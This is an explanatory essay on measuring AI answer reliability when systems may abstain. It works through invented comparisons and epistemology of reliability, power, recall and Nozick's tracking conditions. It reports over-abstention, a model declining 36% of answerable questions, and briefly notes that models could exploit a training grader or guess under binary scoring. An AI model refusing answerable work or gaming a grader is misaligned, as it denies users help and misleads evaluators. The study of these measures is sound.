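# Reliability of AI answers across a whole field when the system may abstain

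## What is at issue when an AI system may decline to answer?

An AI system asked about a subject can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Developers encourage abstention because language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, still produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, when they have no good basis for an answer. A model that abstains where it would have been wrong makes fewer errors, but it also covers less of the subject. Anyone who wants to rely on such a system for a whole field, such as interactions between prescription drugs, has to consider both how often its answers are right and how much of the field they cover. Systems may rank in the opposite order on these two measures.

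OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions, a right answer to 22% and a wrong one to 26%. The older o4-mini declined only 1%, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. Across all questions, o4-mini's accuracy was two percentage points higher, but gpt-5-thinking-mini was far more accurate on the questions it answered, at about 46% against 24%. Both models are now old, but much stronger ones show the same trade-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that on factual questions, without outside sources to consult, the model abstains less often than its predecessor and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

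### Fields, claims and questions

A field is the whole set of claims or questions over which someone wants to judge a system's reliability. It may be as small as a test of a few hundred items or as large as everything customers might ask a pharmacist. Nobody can calculate how often the system abstains or how often it is accurate until the field is fixed, because both rates depend on which items are counted.

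Fields come in two forms, depending on the task. In one, the system receives a claim, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and affirms it, denies it or declines to answer. In the other, it receives an open question, such as when somebody's birthday is, and has to produce the answer itself. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues connect the two in their 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that producing a valid answer implicitly requires a yes/no judgement ("Is this valid?") on each candidate answer. A birthday question has 365 candidates, of which 364 are wrong. A true/false question is the special case with a single wrong answer.

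From this they derive a lower bound on error for a model that has completed only its first stage of training on text. Such a model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate in telling valid responses from invalid ones, tested on an even mix of the two. The bound includes a correction that grows with the ratio of valid to invalid responses. The correction is small for birthdays but can cancel the bound entirely for true/false questions, which they treat separately. A more familiar consequence of this ratio is that a blind guess is right half the time on a true/false question but only about once in 365 tries on a birthday.

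Rewriting an open question as a set of claims changes the accuracy percentage. Suppose a system gives the wrong date for a birthday. As an answer to one question, that is a complete failure. As a set of verdicts on 365 claims ("the birthday is 1 January", "the birthday is 2 January" and so on), the same reply wrongly affirms one claim, wrongly denies another and correctly denies the remaining 363, which makes it more than 99% accurate. A vague reply is harder to grade. Kalai and colleagues give "Sometime in autumn" as the kind of answer that a less overconfident respondent might offer. It rules out about three quarters of the dates and leaves the rest open, so as a set of verdicts it is part answer and part abstention. As a reply to the original question, it does not fit comfortably into any of the usual grades.

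### Right, wrong and declined

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examined popular benchmarks and found that the great majority grade each response as either correct or incorrect, and typically count an abstention as incorrect. Under that rule, an unsure model loses nothing by guessing. They summarise OpenAI's guidance as ranking a correct answer above an abstention, and an abstention above a wrong answer. The ranking does not specify how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, so scores that penalise errors have to set a number for that difference.

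Tests designed to allow abstention record whether a model answers each question correctly, answers it incorrectly or abstains. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* has a separate category for questions that a model does not attempt, and says that a model should ideally give as many correct answers and as few incorrect ones as possible. Recent studies often use a second language model to grade the answers. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), for example, the judging model returns one of three letters, one for each outcome. The researchers used different judges for training and final evaluation, so that the model under test could not raise its final score by exploiting weaknesses it had learned in the first judge.

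Judges need a rule for what counts as declining, and papers set different ones. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the literature, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query but treats it as a matter of degree, from 0 (the system returns its answer) to 1 (it fully abstains). A reply that disclaims any ability to answer and then offers a supposition falls somewhere between. The survey classes ignoring or reframing the question as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests with unanswerable questions, tells its judge to accept "I don't know", other expressions of high uncertainty, or remarks that point out a problem with the question. A reply that takes the question as written and answers it without sufficient caveats does not qualify. The judge in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention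 on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) follows similar instructions. Under them, a model that notices an ambiguity and answers each reading separately can still be labeled as abstaining, although such a reply could be the most informative one available.

The same set of replies can yield different abstention rates, depending on what counts as an abstention. The arithmetic is simplest under a narrow rule that counts only responses that give no answer to the question, such as "I don't know" or a refusal. Under this rule, a hedged answer is marked right or wrong like any other answer.

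### Reasons for declining

Wen and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining by whether they concern the query, the model's knowledge or human values. The reason matters when judging reliability, because an abstention may reveal a gap in the system's knowledge, correctly respond to a defective question or follow from a decision by the company that runs the system.

The most familiar reason for a model to abstain is lack of knowledge. If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data and the model cannot look it up, it can only guess or abstain. Most methods for this kind of abstention estimate the model's confidence in its answer and withhold the answer when the estimate falls below a threshold. How well this works depends on the quality of the estimate, and Wen and colleagues cite several findings that models state more confidence than their accuracy warrants.

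Other questions have no single correct answer. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests models on questions about a supplied text, distinguishes several reasons for this. The wording may be ambiguous, or the text may contradict itself, giving a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. The text may omit the fact that the question asks for, or the question may assume something false, such as a "Mars division" that the company does not have. The level of detail may also differ, as when someone asks for a city's average income and the text gives two individual salaries. A system should decline to answer all of these questions, so a low answer rate on them is not a fault. *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups that wraps a language model in a harness with access to a corpus of sources, answered only 2% of one set of questions about fabricated references, as its designers intended.

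A system can do very well on unanswerable questions by declining too readily on all questions. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that mixes answerable questions with 240 that have no supported answer. Some of these 240 ask about people or institutions with invented names, some ask about a relation between real-sounding things for which no evidence exists, and some leave out information needed for a unique answer. Qwen3-8B abstained on every unanswerable question in the test portion, but also on 36% of the answerable ones. Wen and colleagues call this over-abstention, which a test with only unanswerable questions would not reveal.

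The remaining reason a system may decline to answer is policy. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two versions, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable's safeguards block most biology research tasks. Over a field of such tasks, the two versions would have very different coverage even though the model's abilities are the same. Such coverage can also change when a company adjusts a filter. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version.

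The Fable case also raises the question of what counts as "the system". When Fable blocks a biology request, an older model, Claude Opus 5, answers in its place. The customer may therefore still receive an answer after Fable abstains, but its accuracy depends on Opus 5. The combined accuracy of the two models is what matters to someone who relies on the service.

It is hard to tell from outside why a model declined to answer. Meng and colleagues asked each model to mark whether it was declining because it lacked the knowledge or because of policy, and gave no credit for policy refusals. Eight of their nine models cited policy almost never or not at all. The ninth, the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, cited it on 67% of the questions in a test whose answerable questions come from ordinary trivia, medicine, science and common-sense collections. Policy is unlikely to have been the real obstacle there, so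 a model's own label is weak evidence of why it declined.

### Two systems compared

In an invented example, a field contains 1,000 claims, 500 true and 500 false. System A often declines to answer, while System B gives a verdict on every claim.

| | Affirms | Denies | Declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, true claims | 190 | 10 | 300 | 500 |
| System A, false claims | 5 | 95 | 400 | 500 |
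| System B, true claims | 425 | 75 | 0 | 500 |
| System B, false claims | 75 | 425 | 0 | 500 |

A verdict is right when the system affirms a true claim or denies a false one. A is therefore right 285 times (190 + 95) and wrong 15 times, and B is right 850 times and wrong 150 times. Every claim in this field is either true or false, so none of A's 700 abstentions is a correct response to an unanswerable question. They result from missing knowledge, policy or some mixture of the two, and we cannot tell which from the counts.

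Three basic figures follow from the counts.

| Measure | Definition | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Answers given ÷ all questions | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% | 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | Right answers ÷ answers given | 285 ÷ 300 = 95% | 850 ÷ 1,000 = 85% |
| Overall accuracy | Right answers ÷ all questions | 285 ÷ 1,000 = 28.5% | 850 ÷ 1,000 = 85% |

Wen and colleagues also call coverage the "acceptance rate" and accuracy on answered questions "reliable accuracy". Overall accuracy is the product of the two (for A, 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285), so a system cannot raise it just by withholding some of its answers, though it can if it also improves the answers it gives. On one set of questions, *MuninAI*'s harness cut the share of questions answered from 84% to 63% and the share of those answers that were wrong from 52% to 10%. That works out to a rise in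 overall accuracy from about 41% to about 56%.

Either figure can rate a useless system too highly. Tossing a coin for every claim in the field would give about 500 correct answers, and so a much higher overall accuracy than A's. A system that judged one easy claim correctly and declined the other 999 would have 100% accuracy on answered questions.

The comparison between A and B is less lopsided than either of these, and guessing alone cannot explain B's lead in overall accuracy. Kalai and colleagues, in their 2025 preprint, describe two similar models, one that signals its uncertainty and one that always guesses when unsure. The one that guesses scores higher under right-or-wrong grading with no additional knowledge. But if A tossed a coin for each of the 700 claims it declines, it would gain about 350 right answers and reach 635, still well short of B's 850. Either B has knowledge that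 A lacks, or A declines many claims it could get right. The counts also don't show whether B could match A's 95% by declining the claims on which its confidence is lowest.

A also abstains unevenly, on 300 of the true claims and 400 of the false ones. None of the three figures reflects this difference, but positive and negative reliability do, because they treat true and false claims separately.

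A user who can look elsewhere when a system declines to answer might well prefer A, which makes 15 errors across the whole field, to B, which makes 150. A user who needs a verdict on every claim gets 285 correct verdicts from A and 850 from B. Both users might say they want a reliable source, so the question is which system is the more reliable source on the field.

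## In how many ways can reliability over a field be defined?

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have proposed several definitions of reliability that do not all rank A and B in the same order. These definitions usually concern human believers, but they also apply to any source that gives verdicts on claims. We can treat A's verdict as a belief that the claim is true if A affirms it, or false if A denies it.

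### The proportion of judgments that are true

The best-known definition comes from process reliabilism, a theory of when a belief is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the theory's main form to a 1979 paper in which Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning count as reliable, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. The proportion of true beliefs must be well above half but need not be 100%, and the theory sets no exact threshold.

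The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* also mentions a high ratio of true to false beliefs, which is another way to express the same quantity. A's 285 right and 15 wrong verdicts give a ratio of 19 to 1, or 95% true. B's 850 right and 150 wrong verdicts give about 5.7 to 1, or 85% true. These percentages are each system's accuracy on the questions it answered, so A is more reliable by this definition.

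The ratio therefore leaves out abstentions. This is reasonable in a theory of justification, which assesses beliefs people hold, because declining a question produces no belief to assess. It becomes a limitation when we use the ratio to describe how well a source covers a whole field.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of understanding the share of a process's beliefs that are true. The frequency reading counts only the beliefs that the process produces in the actual world, while the propensity reading also includes those it would produce in other possible situations. If a system has given only one verdict, and that verdict was a lucky guess, its frequency of true verdicts is 100%, but its propensity to give them may be poor. The propensity reading therefore guards against luck but not against extreme caution, since a system disposed to answer only the easiest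 claims would also have an excellent propensity to give true verdicts.

A much stricter standard would count a source as reliable only if it is never wrong. A fails with 15 errors and B with 150, but a system that declines every claim passes. An even stricter standard would require that the source be unable to go wrong. Another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that people would know very little if knowledge required evidence that logically excludes error. Patrizio (2024), in *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals*, imagines a listener who believes people only after ruling out any chance that they are lying or mistaken. Patrizio argues that this listener would be as open to criticism for cynicism as a gullible listener is for believing too much.

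### Gaining truths and avoiding errors

Patrizio connects this objection to the philosopher William James, who argued in 1896 that gaining truths and avoiding falsehoods are separate aims. Someone who believes everything they hear accepts all the falsehoods along with the truths, and believing nothing avoids the falsehoods only by missing the truths as well.

The two aims can be pursued separately only because a believer can withhold judgment. If a system has to give a verdict on all 1,000 claims in our invented field, each extra right verdict means one fewer wrong one. A system that may abstain can reduce its errors without getting anything more right.

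Goldman took up the contrast in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986). In passages that Patrizio quotes, Goldman observes that a believer could achieve complete reliability by being extremely cautious, but would probably remain ignorant of a great deal. Reliability remedies error, while a different quality, which Goldman calls power, remedies ignorance. Power is the capacity to produce a large number of true beliefs or, in a slightly different version, true beliefs in answer to a high proportion of the questions one wants to answer. A method can have a lot of either quality without much of the other.

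In our field, B is the more powerful system on both versions, because it gives more right verdicts and therefore a higher proportion of them, which is its overall accuracy. The number and the proportion can rank systems differently when the systems work in fields of different sizes. If A kept the same rates in a field of 10,000 claims, it would give 2,850 right verdicts, more than B gives in its field of 1,000, but more than 70% of A's field would still lack a right verdict.

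The proportion also depends on who chooses the questions. Palermos (2023), in *Dimensional Reliabilism*, quotes another passage in which Goldman defines power by the questions that a cognitive system wants to answer, or by the problems it has undertaken. This definition is a problem for a system that may decline, because if A "undertakes" only the 300 claims on which it gives a verdict, its power becomes 95%, the same as its reliability. To measure power over a field, the user has to fix the list of questions in advance and keep the declined ones on it.

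Like overall accuracy, power also rewards guessing.

Patrizio recounts that Kelp and colleagues drew a similar contrast in 2020 between an agent's reliability, the proportion of its attempts that succeed, and its productivity, the total number of its successes. Between two equally reliable agents, the more productive one is better.

Patrizio applies this to a debate about testimony. Some philosophers hold that a listener may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt, while others also require a positive reason to trust the speaker. Critics of the permissive policy call it gullible because it leads listeners to believe more falsehoods. Patrizio replies that these critics have compared the policies on reliability alone and should also count the truths that a stricter listener misses. In one example, a woman arrives late at a bar and asks a stranger whether her friend is there yet,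 and the stranger correctly says no. She has no independent reason to trust the stranger, so the stricter policy would stop her from forming this true belief.

Another example compares Randy, who holds one belief, which is true, with Pete, who holds 100, of which 99 are true. Patrizio judges Pete's policy to be better despite the one error, and proposes ranking policies by their overall balance of reliability and productivity. This case is easy because Pete has 98 more true beliefs than Randy and only one more false one. But B has 565 more right verdicts than A and 135 more wrong ones, so we can't rank them this way until someone decides how many right verdicts make up for one wrong one. Patrizio offers no formula for this, and follows Goldman in comparing the problem to ethics, where people weigh individual rights against social justice without a formula.

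Patrizio also suggests that a believer with unlimited time and mental capacity might care only about reliability. By the same reasoning, A's caution matters less to users who can easily look for answers elsewhere.

*The Proper Work of the Intellect* (2019) calls the idea of two competing goals a widespread platitude and argues that the standard understanding of the truth goal is deeply mistaken. That dispute is about the purpose of belief. A user comparing A with B still needs both counts, because when a system may decline to answer, neither count determines the other.

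### More expert than most people

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, later combined the two aims in an account of expertise. As a first attempt, he proposes that experts in a domain have more true beliefs "and/or" fewer false ones about it than most people do. This comparison is not enough, because a person could be slightly less misinformed than everyone else and still know very little. An expert must therefore also have a substantial body of true beliefs and the skill to reach true answers to new questions.

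The choice between "and" and "or" matters for A and B. B has more true beliefs than A but also more false ones, so each system is superior to the other under "or", and neither is under "and". The choice also matters when we compare the systems with people. Suppose a typical person would give verdicts on 400 of the 1,000 claims, 260 of them right and 140 wrong. A does better than this person on both counts. B gives more than three times as many right verdicts as the person but also 150 wrong ones, so B would not count as an expert under "and".

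Goldman's *Expertise* (2016) raises this difficulty in a note about an astronomer who knows about a newly found planet but has one false belief about it. Colleagues who have never heard of the planet may have no false beliefs about it, yet the astronomer is surely the expert. Goldman suggests that experts may need only a comparatively high ratio of true to false beliefs. By that test both A, at 19 to 1, and B, at 5.7 to 1, surpass the typical person, at about 1.9 to 1. But a ratio does not measure how much anyone knows, so the requirement for a body of true beliefs has to exclude systems that answer only a few easy claims. Goldman is vague about how many true beliefs are required, and it is unclear whether A's 285 would be enough.

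Counting beliefs also treats them all as equally important. Goldman says in another note that the comparison should be limited to propositions that are comparatively important for understanding the domain, but that importance is not easy to define. In a field of drug interactions, 285 correct verdicts on rarely combined drugs would matter less than 285 on common and dangerous combinations.

Goldman (2001) also distinguishes a field's primary questions from secondary questions about the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Someone who is largely wrong about the primary questions may still count as an expert in a weak sense if they know the secondary ones thoroughly. Likewise, a system could correctly report what every study of two drugs found and still be wrong about whether the drugs interact. Its reliability would depend on which kind of claim the field contained.

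Jamie Carlin Watson, in *Expertise and Cognition*, raises several objections to accounts of this type. One is that a fixed threshold of true beliefs may exclude historical experts. We think of Copernicus, Kepler and Newton as experts, although physicists now consider many of their beliefs false. They may well have known more than most people of their time, but if they had too few true beliefs to meet the threshold today, they also had too few then. Watson also asks how anyone can identify experts without already knowing which beliefs are true. Tests of AI systems have a version of this problem, because somebody has to supply the correct answers.

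A comparative standard has the opposite drawback, because a source's status can change even when its answers stay the same. B would stop being an expert if most people began to consult a better system and believed its answers.

### Palermos's four kinds of reliability

The measures so far put affirmations and denials together. Palermos separates them, starting from reliabilism's usual requirement that a process produce far more true beliefs than false ones. For example, a mechanism for identifying cats can be right by calling a cat a cat (a true positive, or TP) or by judging that some other object is not a cat (a true negative, TN). It can be wrong by calling something else a cat (a false positive, FP) or by judging that a cat is not one (a false negative, FN). Comparing each kind of true judgment with each kind of false judgment gives four ratios, and statisticians already have a measure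 for each.

We can apply the measures to our field by treating true claims as the cats and affirming a claim as judging that something is a cat.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning in our field | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | Share of affirmed claims that are true | 190 ÷ 195 = 97.4% | 425 ÷ 500 = 85% |
| Negative predictive value | TN ÷ (TN + FN) | Share of denied claims that are false | 95 ÷ 105 = 90.5% | 425 ÷ 500 = 85% |
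| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | Share of true claims that the system affirms | Depends on how we treat silence | 425 ÷ 500 = 85% |
| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | Share of false claims that the system denies | Depends on how we treat silence | 425 ÷ 500 = 85% |

B's four figures are equal only because the field has as many true claims as false ones and B makes the same number of errors on each. A is right on 95% of the questions it answers, but its error rate is higher for denials than for affirmations. About one in ten of its denials is wrong, compared with one in 39 of its affirmations, so a user has more reason to double-check when A denies a claim.

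Palermos argues that the right measure depends on what someone wants to know. An art collector who wants to buy a Picasso needs high precision, so that a painting she judges to be a Picasso really is one. If she wants to buy every Picasso, she also needs high recall. Suppose a sale of 1,000 paintings includes 100 Picassos, and she identifies 20 paintings as Picassos, 19 of them correctly. Her precision is 95%, which may be good enough for buying one painting, but her recall is 19%, so she would miss 81 Picassos.

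Someone who deletes the emails they judge unimportant needs a high negative predictive value, to avoid losing important ones. If the mailbox is full and all the unimportant emails must be deleted, specificity matters too. A doctor with plenty of a cheap medicine needs high recall, to treat most of the people who have a virus. If the medicine runs short, the doctor also needs high precision, to avoid giving it to people who are not infected.

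Palermos also uses recall to defend the claim that evolution produces reliable ways of forming beliefs. Rabbits seem to be a counterexample, because they often run from danger that is not there. The philosopher Peter Graham described their danger detection as unreliable but effective. In Palermos's terms, it has low precision but high recall, so it is reliable for an animal that has to notice nearly every predator.

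High recall is easy to achieve, however. A system that affirmed all 1,000 claims would have a recall of 100%, but a specificity of zero and a precision of 50%. One that denied them all would have a specificity of 100% and a recall of zero. A system can also inflate its precision by affirming only the most obvious truths. A high figure on one of the four measures therefore means little without the others. Palermos accepts a version of this point, and allows that knowing most of something may also require reasonable precision.

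### Rapid tests for Covid

In Palermos's paper, the strongest practical case for separate measures is Covid-19 testing. Rapid antigen tests are reputed to be less reliable than PCR tests, which laboratories use to detect the virus's genetic material. Palermos cites two 2021 studies that give figures for people without symptoms.

| Measure | Innova rapid test | Roche rapid test |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90.3% | 81.4% |
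| Negative predictive value | 99.2% | 99.44% |
| Recall | 40.0% | 71.43% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 99.68% |

A negative result from the Innova test was right more than 99% of the time, yet the test missed 60% of the infected people. Both figures can hold because few of the people tested were infected. If 10,000 people without symptoms were tested and 130 of them were infected, a test with rates close to Innova's would find 52 of the infected people and miss 78. It would correctly clear 9,864 others and give 6 false alarms. The 78 missed cases are 60% of the 130 infections but less than 1% of the 9,942 negative results.

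An anonymous referee objected that epistemologists should consider all the beliefs a process produces and ask whether more are true than false. Palermos replies that both kinds of test do very well on that measure, so it cannot explain the important difference between them. The imagined numbers support this reply. The rapid test gives the right result for 9,916 people, or about 99.2%, but a worthless test that came back negative for everyone would be right about 98.7% of the time.

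The referee's objection is still somewhat persuasive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reliable process as one that produces mostly true beliefs, without sorting them into positive and negative ones. The combined ratio therefore looks like a fifth reading of the definition, arguably the closest to what reliabilists had in mind. Palermos shows that the ratio is a poor guide for finding infected people, but that does not make it a mistaken reading.

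The comparison with PCR is also limited, as Palermos mentions in a note, because researchers used PCR as the standard for deciding who was infected. There are no separate figures for PCR itself, so it has perfect recall by definition, and any infections it missed would not appear in the results.

The Covid example also shows how recall differs from Goldman's power. If we ask whether each person is infected, the rapid test answers correctly more than 99% of the time, so it has great power, but it misses most of the infections. Palermos makes a similar distinction. Power concerns the share of questions or problems a system can deal with, whereas recall and specificity concern the share of its target items that it detects.

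### Knowing that and knowing most

Palermos groups precision and negative predictive value as "correctness" and links them to knowing that something is so, for example that a particular painting is a Picasso. Recall and specificity make up "breadth of scope", which corresponds to knowing most or all of something, such as most of the Picassos in a sale. Epistemologists have concentrated on the first kind of knowledge. Palermos argues that enough correctness does not guarantee breadth, so they need to consider breadth too.

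The counterexample is a population of 100 items, 18 positive and 82 negative. A process correctly identifies 9 of the positives and 81 of the negatives. Of its 10 affirmations, 9 are right, and of its 90 denials, 81 are right, so its precision and negative predictive value are both 90%. Its recall is only 50%, because it misses 9 of the 18 positives.

The counterexample works because positives are rare. It would be impossible in our field of 500 true and 500 false claims if the system had to give a verdict on every claim. A negative predictive value of at least 90% allows at most one false negative for every nine true negatives. There are at most 500 true negatives, so there can be at most 55 false negatives, and the system would have to affirm at least 445 of the 500 true claims, a recall of at least 89%.

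If a system gives a verdict on every claim, we can calculate its recall and specificity from its precision, its negative predictive value and the share of true claims in the field. The calculation fails only when the verdicts carry no information about which claims are true. Palermos is right that correctness alone does not guarantee breadth, but for a system that never abstains, the only other information we need is the share of true claims in the field.

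Abstention makes Palermos's conclusion much stronger. In a field divided equally between true and false claims, A has a precision of 97.4% and a negative predictive value of 90.5%, yet it affirms only 190 of the 500 true claims. A system that may abstain can fail to affirm most of the truths in a field, however common they are.

It is harder to accept the further conclusion that knowing most is a different kind of knowledge from knowing that. To know most of the Picassos in a sale might just be to know, of each of more than half of them, that it is a Picasso, which amounts to many cases of knowing that. The counterexample shows that someone can be in a position to know a few such facts without being in a position to know most of them. Similarly, someone can own one Picasso without owning most of them, but owning most of them is just owning many individual Picassos.

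Palermos's possible answer is that a person might know most of something without knowing the individual facts. Suppose somebody can list most of the Michelin-starred restaurants in their city, but only seven in ten of the restaurants on the list have a star. That precision seems too low for them to know that any particular restaurant has one. Palermos still finds it natural to say that they know most of the starred restaurants. If so, knowing most of something cannot consist of knowing many individual facts.

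The example depends heavily on what "know" means. Knowing a restaurant can mean being familiar with it, and someone can be familiar with most of the starred restaurants without knowing which ones have stars. Palermos also discusses a less favourable case, in which a mechanism finds 10 of 11 cats but calls 90 other animals cats. Its recall is 91% and its precision is 10%, and it seems odd to say that anyone relying on it knows most of the cats. Palermos grants for the sake of argument that knowing most requires precision considerably better than chance, and suggests that experiments on how people use "know" might help settle the matter. The result would not affect the choice between A and B, because a user who needs most of the truths in a field has to ask how many a system finds, whether or not finding them counts as a special kind of knowledge.

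In all these examples, Palermos's mechanisms deliver a verdict on every item. People often suspend judgment, but Palermos argues in a note that the mechanism still produces a verdict, which the person may decline to believe, for instance because they have reason to distrust the mechanism. An AI system might work similarly if a model settled on an answer and a separate filter then withheld it. Its developers could use the withheld answers to calculate all four measures, but users see only the replies the system gives.

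## What are positive and negative reliability, and what does silence do to them?

Palermos defines recall and specificity for mechanisms that give a verdict on every item, so the definitions leave no place for silence. In *Group knowledge and group rationality* (2005), Christian List asks when the joint judgments of committees, expert panels and other groups can amount to knowledge. He defines a similar pair of measures that can account for silence. An agent's positive reliability on a claim is the probability that it believes the claim, given that the claim is true. Its negative reliability is the probability that it does not believe the claim, given that the claim is false.

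We can apply these definitions to an AI system by again treating affirming a claim as believing it. System A affirms 190 of the 500 true claims in our field, so its positive reliability is 38%. It does not affirm 495 of the 500 false claims, so its negative reliability is 99%. System B scores 85% on both measures.

Positive reliability is the same as recall, and silence on a true claim counts as a miss. Negative reliability counts silence on a false claim as a success. Both ways of counting silence come from the theory of knowledge from which List took the measures.

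### Nozick's conditions for knowledge

That theory is Robert Nozick's. In Nozick's *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), an abridged extract from a 1981 book, a person knows something only if four conditions hold: (1) the claim is true, (2) the person believes it, (3) if it were not true, the person would not believe it, and (4) if it were true, the person would believe it. When the last two conditions hold, Nozick says that the belief "tracks" the truth. List's negative reliability measures how well an agent meets condition 3, and positive reliability measures how well it meets condition 4.

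Nozick illustrates the third condition with a belief that somebody in the office owns a Ford. The believer has good evidence that one visitor owns one. That visitor does not, but a second visitor, a stranger, happens to. The belief is true and justified, yet it seems wrong to call it knowledge. If the stranger had not owned a Ford, the believer would still have believed that somebody in the office did, so the third condition fails.

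The fourth condition excludes a stranger case, in which psychologists stimulate the brain of a man floating in a tank and make him believe that he is floating in a tank. He meets the third condition, because he would not believe this if he were not in the tank. But the psychologists could just as easily have given him some other belief, so he would not always believe he was in the tank when he was.

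The third condition requires only that the person not believe a falsehood, not that they believe its negation. Someone who suspends judgment about a false claim therefore meets it, but someone who suspends judgment about a true claim fails the fourth condition. Nozick assumes that every statement under discussion is true or false, with its negation taking the other value, but a person can still believe a statement, believe its negation, or suspend judgment.

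Nozick's conditions differ from List's probabilities in two ways. First, Nozick asks what one person would believe about one claim in situations close to the actual one, whereas we are counting verdicts over a whole field. A's 38% is therefore an average, and A might nearly always affirm the truth on some topics and never on others. Second, Nozick requires the person to hold the belief in question. Negative reliability alone does not require this, so a system that never speaks scores 100% even though it knows nothing. List offers the two probabilities as a simple measure and allows readers to substitute another account of knowledge if they prefer one.

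### Not affirming a false claim and denying it

List calls judgments complete if, for every claim, the agent accepts either the claim or its negation. An agent with complete judgments denies every false claim it does not affirm, so its negative reliability equals its specificity. This is true of B, which gives a verdict on every claim.

Negative reliability and specificity can differ when a system may abstain. Of the 495 false claims that A does not affirm, it denies 95 and declines to answer 400. Its negative reliability, which counts both denials and abstentions, is 99%, while its specificity, which counts only denials, is 19%.

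| Measure | System A | System B | A system that never speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reliability | 190 ÷ 500 = 38% | 425 ÷ 500 = 85% | 0% |
| Negative reliability | 495 ÷ 500 = 99% | 425 ÷ 500 = 85% | 100% |
| Specificity | 95 ÷ 500 = 19% | 425 ÷ 500 = 85% | 0% |

Which of the two measures matters depends on what the user does when the system is silent. Suppose each claim in the field states that two particular drugs are safe to take together, and a cautious pharmacist dispenses a pair only if the system affirms that it is safe. Silence then protects the patient as well as a denial does. The pharmacist would dispense 5 of the 500 dangerous pairs with A and 75 with B, as the systems' negative reliabilities of 99% and 85% imply. But with A, the pharmacist would also hold back 310 of the 500 safe pairs, compared with 75 with B.

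A second pharmacist dispenses every pair unless the system denies that it is safe. Silence then has the same effect as approval, so specificity is the relevant measure. A denies the safety of only 95 of the dangerous pairs, so the pharmacist dispenses the other 405. With B, the pharmacist still dispenses only 75 dangerous pairs. A is therefore safer than B for the first pharmacist but much more dangerous for the second, although it gives both the same replies.

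Negative reliability is also easy to improve by saying less. Withholding an affirmation never lowers it, and raises it whenever the affirmation would have been false. Withholding a true affirmation does lower positive reliability, so the two measures need to be read together. Neither measure counts denials, however. If A stayed silent instead of issuing its 105 denials, its positive reliability would still be 38% and its negative reliability 99%, but the second pharmacist would lose every warning. Specificity would fall from 19% to zero, so anyone who cares about denials needs that figure as well.

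### Replacing each claim with its negation

The figures also depend on the wording of the claims. Suppose the pairs of drugs are the same, but each claim now states that the two drugs are dangerous together, so the true claims are the ones about dangerous pairs. Suppose also that A affirms the new claim exactly when it denied the old one, and is silent on the same pairs as before. (Real systems may be less consistent when the wording changes.) A then affirms 95 of the 500 true claims, a positive reliability of 19%. It wrongly affirms 10 of the 500 false ones, so its negative reliability is 98%.

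A has given the same information about every pair, yet its positive reliability has halved, because positive reliability on the negated claims equals specificity on the original ones. B's figures stay at 85% because it is equally good with true and false claims. For a system like A, a positive reliability of 38% means little unless we also know whether the claims were in their original or negated form.

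We can remove this dependence by putting both versions of every claim into the field, which would then contain 2,000 claims, exactly half of them true. A would affirm 285 of the 1,000 true claims (190 + 95) and 15 of the 1,000 false ones (5 + 10), for a positive reliability of 28.5% and a negative reliability of 98.5%. The first figure is A's overall accuracy on the original field. The second is 100% minus the share of the original questions that A answers wrongly, which is 15 in 1,000. However, these figures no longer show that A is better at recognising truths than falsehoods. If that difference matters, as it does to the second pharmacist, we should keep the claims in one form and publish the rates of affirming, denying and declining separately for true and false claims.

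### A group that speaks only when its members agree

List discusses silence as a way for a group to avoid contradicting itself. In one example, three experts have to report on air pollution in a city. They consider whether particle levels exceed a certain limit, whether exceeding the limit would significantly raise residents' risk of respiratory disease, and whether residents do have a significantly raised risk. The first expert accepts all three claims. The second accepts only that levels exceed the limit, and the third accepts only that exceeding it would raise the risk. Each expert is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the first two claims and a majority rejects the third, which follows from them.

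The group can avoid this problem by adopting a unanimity rule. Under this rule, it affirms a claim only if all members affirm it, denies a claim only if they all deny it, and otherwise makes no judgment. In the pollution case, it would make no judgment on any of the three claims. List observes that an expert committee usually cannot abstain like this, because people expect it to take a position.

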